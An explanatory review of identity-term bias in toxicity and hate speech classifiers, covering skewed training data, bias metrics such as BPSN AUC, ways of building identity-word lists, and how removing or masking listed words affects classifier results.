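# Removing listed words to reduce identity-term bias, and why word lists miss biased terms

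## How identity words come to count as evidence of abuse

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be abusive. Newspapers, forums and social media companies use such programs to sort or block comments. Many of these classifiers give high scores to harmless comments that merely contain an identity term, meaning a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "Muslim", "woman" or "deaf". The simplest remedy is word removal, in which developers delete every word on a curated list from the training texts. How well this works depends on what causes the high scores and on what one measures.

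The classifier gives a text one or more scores, usually between 0 and 1. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes the usual arrangement. A website sends a comment to the service, the service returns a score for each category of abuse, and the website chooses the threshold above which it acts. It may delete the comment, pass it to a human moderator or stop recommending it to other readers. "Toxicity" covers anything rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, covering attacks on people for their race, religion, gender or a similar attribute. The best-known service, Perspective API, comes from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close on December 31, 2026,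 but much of the research on identity terms relies on it.

Developers now build most classifiers in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words from their context in a very large body of general text, with no human labels. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for one task, here as "toxic" or "not toxic". HateBERT, one of the models tested in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024), started as the language model BERT, was trained further on over a million posts from banned Reddit communities, and was then fine-tuned on a labelled set of offensive messages. Some researchers skip fine-tuning. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), general language models label news comments after being told to act as "a careful content moderator".

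### Skewed training data

Early classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the fault to this training data.

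The cause is simple arithmetic. The word "gay" appeared in about 0.5% of all the comments and in 3% of the toxic ones. A comment containing it was therefore 3 / 0.5 = 6 times as likely as the average comment to be toxic. In the team's test sample from the same source 9.6% of comments were toxic, so if the training data had a similar share, something like 58% of the comments with "gay" in them were toxic. A classifier that looked at that one word and nothing else would do better to answer "toxic" than "harmless". Other identity terms were skewed too, though by very different amounts:

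| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

The network that Dixon and colleagues used could in principle have taken the surrounding words into account. But training corrects a classifier only where it makes mistakes, and treating "gay" as evidence of abuse caused few mistakes because few harmless comments in the data contained the word.

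Comments about some identity groups are also more often toxic outside Wikipedia. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) assembled 1.8 million comments from online forums, now known as Civil Comments, and asked raters which groups about 450,000 of them referred to. Raters found 8% of all the comments toxic, compared with 28% of those that referred to homosexual people and 21% of those that referred to transgender people. Part of the skew therefore reflects whom people attack online.

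The way researchers collect data can make identity-term bias much worse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, annotators would have to label a random sample of 10,000 tweets to find at most 300 abusive ones. The Wikipedia data was adjusted only mildly for this, by adding posts from users whom the site had blocked for personal attacks. Many other teams search for words or topics that they expect to find near abuse, and label the results.

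Wiegand and colleagues showed how the search terms used to collect tweets can bias a classifier. They took a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had gathered with 17 search terms, and ranked its words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance; for "gay" and toxicity in the Wikipedia data, it is the logarithm of 6. In a set of tweets sampled almost at random, swear words and slurs ranked highest. In the Waseem and Hovy set, the top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because the search had collected many sexist tweets about women who commentate on football. In a test by Wiegand and colleagues, a classifier trained on that set flagged as abusive 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5%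 were abusive.

Identity terms are affected in the same way, probably more than most words, because people looking for hate speech tend to search for them. In another of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, a widely used set of 20,148 posts, by filtering Twitter and the social network Gab with a word list merged from three earlier projects. Annotators judged 57% of the posts hateful or offensive, but among the sentences with neutral identity terms that Hartmann and colleagues drew from the set, 85% were labelled hate speech. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) points out that most people who collect such data do not know how common their search words are in ordinary use. They can therefore hardly tell how much they have skewed the data.

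### Unintended bias and the template test

Every classifier has an intended bias; a toxicity classifier, for example, should favour high scores for toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues call a bias unintended when a model performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. This definition concerns the content of the comments, so researchers can apply it without knowing who wrote them, information they usually lack.

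To test for it, the team wrote sentence templates and filled the blank in each with terms from a hand-made list of 50. Whichever term is used, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic. This produced 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic. Since the sentences for "gay" and the sentences for "Canadian" are otherwise identical, any difference in how the classifier handles them must come from the word. But real comments don't look much like the templates, and the test can only find bias attached to words on the list.

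Pretrained models still have this problem. Jin and colleagues ran a similar test with 333 templates and seven groups on HateBERT, Perspective, two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and a model called ToxDect-roberta. All of them gave higher hatefulness scores when the template named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. The larger Llama Guard model was less affected than the smaller one. ToxDect-roberta, whose makers trained it specifically to reduce bias, had the largest bias, with scores for Black people 33.9 percentage points above the typical score for the same template.

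### How researchers measure the bias

The most direct measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a real example from Civil Comments, in which a classifier flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments in a test set of 4,000, a false positive rate of 3.2%. Bias depends on how much this rate varies between terms. Dixon and colleagues measure that variation by adding up the absolute differences between the overall rate and each term's rate. This sum, the false positive equality difference, is 0 when every term has the same rate. For example, if three terms appear in equally many harmless sentences and have rates of 30%, 6% and 6%, the overall rate is 14% and the sum is 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 percentage points.

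A classifier's false positive rate depends on the test set, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts from Civil Comments and 42.3% of those from HateXplain, where the harmless posts are full of the words that the collectors searched for.

F1 measures overall quality. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches:

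F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* flagged 314 comments, including 196 of the 316 toxic ones. Its precision, recall and F1 are all about 62%. Its accuracy is much higher, at 94%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 92% on the same comments.

A high F1 can result from skewed data. The classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets reached an F1 of 80.5% on other tweets from that set. F1 fell to 74.7% when they removed 25 topic words such as "football", and was between 53% and 62% when they tested the classifier on five other datasets. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, found a similar effect with tweets collected through a single search pattern, an identity group followed by a negative verb. F1 dropped by 15 to 20 points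 on more varied tweets. So when a bias remedy lowers F1 by a few points on the dataset a classifier was trained on, some of those points may have reflected only the skew in that dataset.

Both F1 and the false positive rate depend on the threshold, which websites set for themselves. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means a coin flip. Borkan and colleagues derived three versions of it, which compare comments about one group (the subgroup) with all the rest (the background). Eight invented comments are enough to show how they work:

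| Comments | Scores |
|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Background, toxic | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Containing "gay", harmless | 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Containing "gay", toxic | 0.85 and 0.9 |

- Subgroup AUC uses only the comments with "gay". Both toxic ones score above both harmless ones, so all four pairs are in order and the value is 1.0.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) sets toxic background comments against harmless comments with "gay". One pair of the four is in the wrong order, since the harmless 0.7 beats the toxic 0.6, and the value is 0.75. A low BPSN AUC warns of false positives for the group.
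- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) sets harmless background comments against toxic comments with "gay". All four pairs are in order, so the value is 1.0. A low figure here would mean that the classifier tends to miss abuse aimed at the group.

The example resembles what Borkan and colleagues found in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was high, at 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually outscored a toxic sentence without it. For "gay", the subgroup AUC was also 0.98 and the BPSN AUC was 0.57. Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data for a later version, which had BPSN AUCs of 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

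Some papers, including the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, still use an older measure called pinned AUC, which mixes comments about the group with a general sample. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) advise against it in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. When they deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test, the first model's pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model looked less biased even though it hadn't changed.

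The last measure, the true positive rate gap, is the difference between the true positive rate, or recall, for a subgroup and for the background at a given threshold. In the eight-comment example, the classifier catches all the toxic comments in both groups at a threshold of 0.5, so the gap is zero, but it wrongly flags half of the harmless comments with "gay" and none of the others. At 0.75 it has no false positives, but it catches both toxic comments with "gay" and only one of the two in the background, a gap of 50 points. Raising the threshold has replaced unequal false positives with unequal false negatives. Differences in recall can be large in practice. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, Perspective caught 97% of hateful messages about Black people and 55% of those about disabled people.

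### Who is harmed

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased score from the harm it can do, which depends on how people use the score. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the bias harms people who want to write about being gay. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one after review, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch together, the same bias may not harm any commenter.

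Identity-term bias is most worrying when sites delete posts automatically, and the services they would use for this still rely on identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and it flagged 385. Across their tests, sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the corresponding majority term. The wrongly flagged texts included plain descriptions, replies arguing against hate speech, and reclaimed slurs. These errors harm the people the classifier is meant to protect, or those who speak up for them. Hartmann and colleagues cite research reporting that wrongful removals lead disabled content creators to censor themselves and withdraw.

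The harm can also reach people who never post on a moderated site. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, ran its harmless examples through the hate speech classifier that helps filter Dolma, a large open text dataset for training language models. The classifier marked 7.8% of them as toxic, and a version of HateBERT marked 31.2%. If a filter like this discards what it flags, language models trained on the remaining text learn from fewer examples of how queer people talk.

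### Two kinds of word list

Deleting words is an old idea with two quite different purposes, and researchers use the same names ("lexicon", "word bank", "blocklist") for both kinds of list.

The words on a list of identity terms are mostly harmless in themselves. Developers remove them from a classifier's training texts so that the classifier stops reacting to them. They reason that "Muslim" predicts abuse only because of who gets attacked and how the data was assembled, so the classifier should not rely on it.

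Developers use lists of offensive words, including slurs, swear words and sexual terms, to filter a language model's pretraining text so that the model never learns the words or what surrounds them. The same filtering would make little sense for a toxicity classifier, which needs such words to detect abuse. In the Wikipedia data, 77% of the abusive comments contained at least one entry from the lexicon of abusive words that Wiegand and colleagues used.

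Identity terms and slurs overlap. "Queer" is among the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues counted, but it has also been a slur for most of its history. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) define identity terms as negative phrases used for a group and give an anti-Jewish slur as their example, whereas the list of Dixon and colleagues consists almost entirely of ordinary names for groups. Two research teams can therefore both report removing "identity terms" when they deleted quite different words.

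## How word lists are built and how the words are removed

Word removal changes only the listed words in a text, so its effect depends mainly on which words are on the list. Some researchers write the list from their own knowledge, and others extract it from a trained classifier or from word counts. The resulting lists overlap less than one might expect. Researchers also remove the words in different ways and sometimes use the same name for different procedures.

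### Lists written by hand

Dixon and colleagues compiled their list of about 50 terms themselves. It covers sexuality and gender ("lesbian", "straight", "nonbinary"), ethnicity and nationality ("latinx", "canadian"), religion ("sikh", "taoist"), age ("teenage", "elderly") and disability ("blind", "deaf", "paralyzed"). It includes majority terms because the team wanted to compare "gay" with "straight". Nearly all the terms are adjectives, probably because they had to fit template sentences such as "I am a ___ person". The list therefore lacks nouns such as "woman", "Jew" and "immigrant", and plurals such as "Muslims".

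The team made the list to measure bias and to decide where the training data needed more harmless examples. Other researchers, including Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, have since used it to remove words. A list that works well for measurement may be too short for removal. A missing word leaves one group untested when the list is used to measure bias, but when the list is used for removal, the classifier keeps learning from that word.

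Another approach is to sort an existing list. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) divides a list of words that tend to trigger toxicity classifiers into three groups. The first contains harmless mentions of minorities, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". The second contains mentions that may be offensive depending on who is speaking, including slurs, outdated names and reclaimed slurs. The third contains swear words unrelated to any group. The team concedes that this sorting is subjective.

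A list written by hand can include groups that hardly appear in the data, but nobody knows how well its terms match what people write. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *MABPD*. Their list covers loaded political language in news articles rather than identity terms, but they also made it by writing down terms that fitted their definitions. They did not measure whether a second person would have chosen the same terms. Of the 449 terms in the file they released, 336 do not occur in the 4,121 sentences on which they tested their system. Another 342 terms exist only in the program's source code, so anyone who reuses the published file gets little more than half of the 793 terms the program uses.

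### Lists taken from a classifier's weights

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, let a simple classifier suggest the words. They trained it on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. This type of classifier, a logistic regression on a "bag of words", ignores word order and gives each word a single weight. The score of a post is

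score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where b is a constant, x₁ measures how often the first word occurs in the post (with less credit for words that are common everywhere), and w₁ is the weight that the classifier has learned for it. A word with a large positive weight raises the score in any sentence, however harmless. The team looked through the words with the largest weights and picked out 25 that identify a group.

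The list has the nouns that Dixon's lacks, with separate entries for "jew" and "jews", "muslim" and "muslims", and "black" and "blacks". Only nine of its 25 entries are also among Dixon's 50. It includes "africans" but not "african", and "lesbian" but not "lesbians". It also includes "race" and "religion", which don't name any particular group. One entry is misspelled as "democat". If that misspelling was also in the team's program, the program never removed "democrat".

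A list made this way is specific to its dataset. For a second dataset, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues kept only the 10 terms that also had large weights there. The shorter list omits "gay", "women" and "white". Those words would therefore remain in the input to a classifier trained on the Stormfront posts, on the assumption that they would not strongly bias it.

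### Lists ranked by statistics and judged by people

The most careful procedure is that of Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, who ranked words by their association with hate speech and then asked people what each word was. They measured the association with PMI. For a word t and a class of texts c, such as toxic comments,

PMI(t, c) = log₂ [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ]

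Here p(t, c) is the share of all texts that contain the word and belong to the class, p(t) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that belong to the class. If the word and the class were unrelated, p(t, c) would equal p(t) × p(c), the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0.

Dividing p(t, c) by p(c) gives the share of toxic comments that contain the word, so the whole fraction is the ratio of that share to the word's share of all comments. For "gay" in the Wikipedia data, the ratio is 6 and the PMI is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The PMI is 1 bit for "Muslim", about 0.2 for "black", and about −0.6 for "heterosexual". Ramponi and Tonelli set all negative values to zero because they are unreliable in small datasets.

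PMI is known to overrate rare words. Suppose that a misspelling occurs once in the Wikipedia data, in a toxic comment. Every comment that contains it is then toxic, so its PMI is log₂ (1 / p(c)). If 9.6% of the comments are toxic, its PMI is 3.4 bits, compared with 2.6 for "gay". Panda and colleagues, who use PMI to find words that accompany identity terms, correct for this by dividing PMI by −log₂ p(t, c), which is large for rare combinations. The misspelling then scores 3.4 / 17.0 = 0.20, below "gay" at 2.6 / 8.4 = 0.31.

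Ramponi and Tonelli compared posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, using datasets whose creators had avoided keyword searches. They deleted duplicates, which inflate the scores of the words they contain. The Twitter dataset alone had 10,911 duplicates, and some tweets had more than 100 copies. They then computed each word's PMI with hate speech separately for each platform, scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, took logarithms to make them less uneven, and averaged the four results.

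Averaging lowers the rank of words that matter on only one platform. On Twitter, the third-highest word was "rt", which marks a retweet and has no meaning on the other sites. The top ten of the combined ranking includes "white", "black", "jews" and "women", but not "rt".

Two annotators with experience of work on hate speech then judged the top 200 items, with five example posts for each. They decided whether an item was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority. The usual measure of agreement in such tasks is Cohen's kappa:

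κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.69 on their own and 0.83 after discussing their differences. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 30% of the items, these scores correspond to agreement on 78% and 88% of them. Some of the remaining disputes were over fragments of words, and others were over what a term means. Ramponi and Tonelli left the disputed items out of their experiments.

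The two judgements together give four categories, which extend the three groups of Zhou and colleagues:

| | Related to identity | Not related to identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** (a real sign of hate speech) | slurs, stereotyping names, reclaimed slurs | swear words, "kill", "stupid", "filthy" |
| **Spurious** (no good reason to expect hate speech) | "muslim", "woman", "gay", "lgbt" | "people", "streets", "kids", "yeah" |

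The words are divided into groups because they call for different treatment. A classifier should react to slurs, so deleting them from its training data would make it perform worse. Words like "streets" are a problem mainly when developers move the classifier to another platform, where people use them differently. Only the spurious identity words cause the bias that word removal is meant to fix. The published list contains 40 of them, along with about 80 spurious items unrelated to identity.

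Human judgement doesn't settle every case. Zhou and colleagues class "queer" as possibly offensive because it is a reclaimed slur, while Ramponi and Tonelli list it as a spurious identity word. Ramponi and Tonelli's definition of that category mentions social minorities, yet their list includes "white", "male", "americans" and "guy", so applying it unchanged deletes even ordinary uses of "guy".

Eighteen of Kennedy's 25 terms are also on this list, perhaps partly because both teams used posts from Gab. Neither list includes "deaf", "blind" or "elderly", which are all on Dixon's list. A word can rank high in a dataset only if it appears there often enough and is used in abuse.

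### Letting a program choose

*Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) proposes two automatic tests to replace human selection of words. The tests look for "bias sensitive words", meaning any words to which a classifier reacts unreasonably strongly.

One method selects every word in the training data that passes a minimum frequency and occurs in more hateful texts than neutral ones, then ranks the most widespread words first. The second condition is hard to meet where hateful texts are scarce. Probably more than half of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic, so "gay" is selected. But only about 19% of those containing "muslim" are toxic, so "muslim" is left out even though it is skewed toward toxic comments.

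The other test needs only the classifier. The researchers submit each word as a complete text and flag it if the predicted probability of hate reaches a threshold, usually about 0.5. If "muslims" scores 0.81, for example, it counts as bias sensitive. The test works even on a commercial service whose training data is secret, and the team used it to test a vocabulary of 400,000 words on Perspective.

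Neither test produces a list of identity terms. On the Wikipedia data, the tests found words such as "nerd", "basement", "donkey", "kitten" and "wash". On a set of tweets that others had gathered by searching for swear words and slurs, they found words such as "lol", "my", "yeah", "lovin" and "goodnight". Of the 41 words that Badjatiya and colleagues print, only "girl" and "jew" are clearly identity terms. The words do reveal real faults, since one of the team's classifiers gave "i gotta go" a 0.71 probability of being hateful. But they would be little help to someone who wants to protect Muslims or gay people from false positives.

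Badjatiya and colleagues argue that their lists are better than the handmade one because the untreated classifier is hardly biased towards the handmade terms. Their evidence is the average amount by which the classifier's probability for each word, submitted alone, exceeds 0.5. On the Wikipedia data, this average is 0.014 for the handmade list, compared with 0.067 and 0.051 for the automatic ones. This is weak evidence, because one of the automatic tests selects words for scoring high on their own, which makes a high average unsurprising. A low average can also hide a serious problem with a few terms. An average of 0.014 over 50 words is a total of about 0.7, which "gay" and "homosexual" alone could produce by scoring 0.86 each while the other 48 stayed below 0.5.

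Large language models now help select the words. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) started from 11,310 English entries that the online dictionary Wiktionary labels "derogatory", "offensive" or similar. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped discard terms that are not derogatory towards a group, which left 3,904. It also recorded which characteristic each term attacks and described when the term is or isn't offensive. Two legal experts checked a tenth of the English entries and were satisfied with more than 90% of them. People filtered the Greek terms by hand, cutting 965 to 288. These lists contain offensive words and were made to detect and explain hate speech. Lists of neutral identity terms have also grown, to as many as 15,123 entries in *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023).

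### Removing words, masking them and dropping texts

The three main ways to apply a finished list are to delete the listed words (word removal), to replace each one with the same placeholder (masking), and to discard every text that contains one (instance deletion).

Two sentences that Kennedy and colleagues print show what each operation does. One is from a *New York Times* article: "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The other is from a post on Gab: "blacks will always be the most backward race in the world". A classifier based on BERT marked both of the texts they come from as hate speech, and was right only about the second. Kennedy's list contains "black", "blacks" and "race". With TERM as the placeholder, the sentences become:

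| Operation | Harmless sentence | Hateful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Word removal | the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is against | will always be the most backward in the world |
| Masking | the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is TERM against TERM | TERM will always be the most backward TERM in the world |
| Instance deletion | (no text) | (no text) |

Word removal does the most damage to the hateful sentence. The sentence was hateful because it combined an insult with a racial group, and without "blacks" the remaining words could describe a railway or a tax system. The sentence keeps its label, so the classifier learns that "will always be the most backward in the world" is hate speech. It can only associate the label with the words that are left, such as "backward", "always" or "world".

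Removing "Muslim" from the template sentence "Muslim people are gross and universally terrible" causes a different loss. The sentence is still rude, so a toxicity classifier can learn something sensible from it. But it now insults people in general, which isn't hate speech under the usual definitions. Word removal therefore does less damage in tasks that depend less on who is under attack.

The harmless sentence also loses its meaning, and a classifier that weighs words one by one could still flag it because "threatening" and "hatred" remain.

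Masking preserves more information, because the text still shows that the writer put some group at the bottom of a ranking, though not which group. If the list is broad, the text doesn't show even that the target is a group, because the placeholder may stand for "muslim", "guy" or "america". Masking also removes the difference between an insult aimed at a minority and the same insult aimed at a majority, a distinction that some definitions of hate speech require.

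Ramponi and Tonelli give another reason to prefer masking. During training, the classifier can learn to associate hate with the placeholder rather than with the words around it. They use a placeholder symbol that never occurs in real posts, so whatever the classifier has learned about it cannot cause a false positive later. In their tests, masking identity words reduced false positives more than deleting them did.

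The choice of placeholder may matter. Panda and colleagues use the symbol that stood for hidden words in BERT's pretraining. They found that an underscore worked about as well and the symbol for unknown words worked less well. They call their procedure "scrubbing", a name that other papers use for plain deletion.

Instance deletion avoids broken sentences but loses far more text. About 640 Wikipedia comments contain "gay", and by the earlier estimate of 58%, roughly 370 of them are toxic and 270 are harmless. Dropping them all removes the skew, but the classifier can then no longer learn from the harmless ones that "gay" is an ordinary word. Harmless identity mentions occurred in 4.4% of the training tweets that Zhou and colleagues studied, so deleting those tweets would remove about one in 23. Such losses matter less in pretraining, where text is plentiful.

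### Replacing a word with a broader one

Between deletion and leaving a word alone there is a compromise, which is to replace it with something more general. Badjatiya and colleagues tried several replacements:

- the word's part of speech, so that "Muhammad" becomes "noun";
- the type of name it is, such as "person" or "organization";
- a broader term from WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones, from any of six starting levels;
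- a random choice among words with similar meanings;
- an artificial word whose numerical representation is the average of the original word and its closest neighbours.

They tested these on Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, using the handmade list. They measured bias by adding up the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC, so a lower total means less bias.

| Treatment | Bias | AUC on the templates |
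|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 0.948 |
| Added harmless examples (Dixon and colleagues) | 1.70 | 0.957 |
| Type of name | 2.89 | 0.945 |
| Random similar word | 3.48 | 0.910 |
| WordNet, best of six levels | 1.63 | 0.958 |
| Part of speech | 1.05 | 0.958 |
| Averaged representation | 0.63 | 0.971 |

The best method reduced the average gap across 50 terms from about 0.056 to 0.013. The classifier's AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed, from 0.957 without treatment to 0.955. Random replacement made the bias worse, perhaps because the nearest neighbours of an identity term are often other identity terms, which then appear in its toxic contexts.

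These figures need some caution, partly because pinned AUC is the measure that Borkan and colleagues later advised against. The averaged representation also has an advantage that has little to do with learning. When the team submitted the handmade terms one at a time, the classifier gave them all the same score, as one would expect if the replacement had made them look alike. If so, the classifier cannot treat "gay" and "canadian" differently, but it also cannot recognise an attack on either group.

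The WordNet replacements show how hard it is to find a neutral broader term automatically. "Muslim" becomes "person", as intended, but at the lowest level "straight" becomes "homosexual" and "queer" becomes an anti-gay slur. Starting at a higher level avoids this, but the words then become "cause", "entity" or "object", which are no more informative than a placeholder. No single level suits all groups, since "Muslim" needs two steps to reach a suitable general term and "Hindu" needs three.

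### Training texts only, or new texts as well

Developers must also decide whether to remove the words only from the texts used to train the classifier or also from the texts it later classifies. Kennedy and colleagues removed them from both training and test sentences. Ramponi and Tonelli removed them from the training data and the development data, which they used to choose between versions of the model, but not from the test posts. Their procedure differs from Kennedy's on this point, although they describe the two as matching.

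If a program strips the listed words from every new comment, "I am a gay person" and "I am a canadian person" become the same text before classification, so they must get the same score. This removes any bias between listed terms in a template test, whatever the classifier has learned. But it also removes the listed words that identify whom a comment attacks, so "Deport all Muslims" becomes "deport all".

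If developers remove the listed words only from the training data, the texts the classifier handles in use will still contain words like "gay" and "Muslims". A simple classifier trained from scratch has no weight for such a word, so the result is much the same as deleting it. A pretrained model has already learned the word from general text, so the word can still affect its output. The style of the text also changes between training and use, because the training sentences have words missing and the later ones are complete.

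### What counts as a match

The crudest method deletes the letters of a listed word wherever they appear, even inside other words. With Dixon's list, which includes "male", this turns "female" into "fe", "told" into "t", "translation" into "lation" and "Caucasian" into "Cauc". It can also damage longer entries on the same list, reducing "transgender" to "gender" if the program removes "trans" first.

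Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the name spell an obscene word. People in Penistone and Clitheroe have had similar trouble. The problem still occurs. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said a main reason for renaming a fictional god was that automatic filters had found a racial slur in the old name. The usual fix is to add a list of exceptions. Joshi and colleagues keep one with 234 entries, such as "interest rate" and "polling day", that their system must not treat as loaded language.

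Matching only whole words prevents these accidents but misses variants of the listed words. "Muslim" no longer matches "Muslims", so Kennedy's list has to contain both. Neither matches a hashtag that runs several words together, so Ramponi and Tonelli split hashtags into words beforehand. A whole-word match can also have the wrong meaning. In 2008 a news site that automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual". In 2010 Microsoft suspended an Xbox player whose profile gave his home as Fort Gay, a real town in West Virginia. Dixon's list includes "old", "straight", "blind" and "white", so whole-word removal also deletes these words from phrases such as "old photographs", "straight answers" and "white wine".

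Matching by lemma, a word's dictionary form, lets the entry "woman" also match "women" and "Muslim" also match "Muslims". But it also merges forms that people use differently. "Blacks" and "black" are separate entries on Kennedy's list because the classifier had learned a separate weight for each. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote 26 search patterns to find harmless identity mentions, each of which can match several spellings or endings of a word.

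Models such as BERT split rare words into pieces before processing them, so "homophobia" becomes "homo" and "phobia". Ramponi and Tonelli ranked and judged these pieces instead of whole words so that their list would match what the model receives. This lets them separate meaningful pieces from endings, but it also produces strange results. The highest-ranked item was the plural ending "-s", which the model splits off when the whole word isn't in its vocabulary. The 40 identity items include "-grate", presumably from words like "immigrate". They also include "homo", so removing them changes "homophobia" to "phobia", even in a post that condemns homophobia.

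None of these rules depends on what a word means in its sentence. Liartis and colleagues add a check for this. Their program matches terms by lemma and keeps the longest match where several overlap. It then uses a language model to classify whether the writer used the term offensively, based on the text and the term's dictionary description. For example, the Greek word for "sister" can also mean "nun" or be an insult for gay men, and only the context shows which is meant. The same check could in principle prevent word removal from altering "Fort Gay" and "white wine", but it would require running a large model on every match.

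## How word removal performs in hate speech and toxicity tests

Most evidence about word removal comes from studies that used it as a simple baseline for a new method, and their results disagree. In one experiment, removal more than halved the number of harmless news articles that a classifier flagged. In another, it lowered the false positive rate in most cases but raised it in two. In a third, masking and instance deletion left a classifier slightly more biased. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which words the researchers listed, which texts they altered and how they measured bias.

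### News articles as a test of false positives

Kennedy and colleagues removed their listed words from both the training texts and the test texts. They tried this with a bag-of-words classifier and BERT, on Gab posts and on sentences from Stormfront. The Gab test set had 1,586 posts, 372 of them hateful, and the Stormfront test set had 1,998 sentences, 246 of them hateful.

To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 terms on their Gab list, balanced across the terms. They assumed that the articles contain no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every article a classifier flagged as a mistake. For the shorter Stormfront list, they used 5,000 articles containing its ten terms. Each cell below gives the percentage without removal, then with it. The BERT figures are averages of ten runs.

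| Training data and classifier | News articles correctly passed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, bag of words | 75.6 → 89.7 | 56.7 → 52.2 | 62.8 → 54.7 | 59.6 → 53.4 |
| Gab, BERT | 77.8 → 89.8 | 66.8 → 60.1 | 69.9 → 67.6 | 67.9 → 63.4 |
| Stormfront, bag of words | 66.8 → 81.3 | 58.1 → 55.7 | 37.0 → 36.2 | 45.2 → 43.9 |
| Stormfront, BERT | 92.3 → 92.5 | 54.4 → 57.0 | 57.8 → 53.2 | 55.4 → 54.6 |

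With BERT trained on Gab, the number of wrongly flagged news articles fell from about 2,780 to 1,280, but the classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts. Individual runs varied a lot, but the gain on news articles is about six times its standard error (the uncertainty in the difference between two averages) and the loss in F1 is about three times, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The fall in recall is less certain, at about twice its standard error.

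Word removal improved results on news articles but not on posts from Gab, the kind of text the classifiers had learned from. The bag-of-words classifier did worse on Gab posts after removal. The published percentages imply that it caught 211 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 125 harmless ones before removal, then caught 194 and wrongly flagged 161 afterwards. BERT's average precision and recall imply about 107 wrongly flagged posts both before and after.

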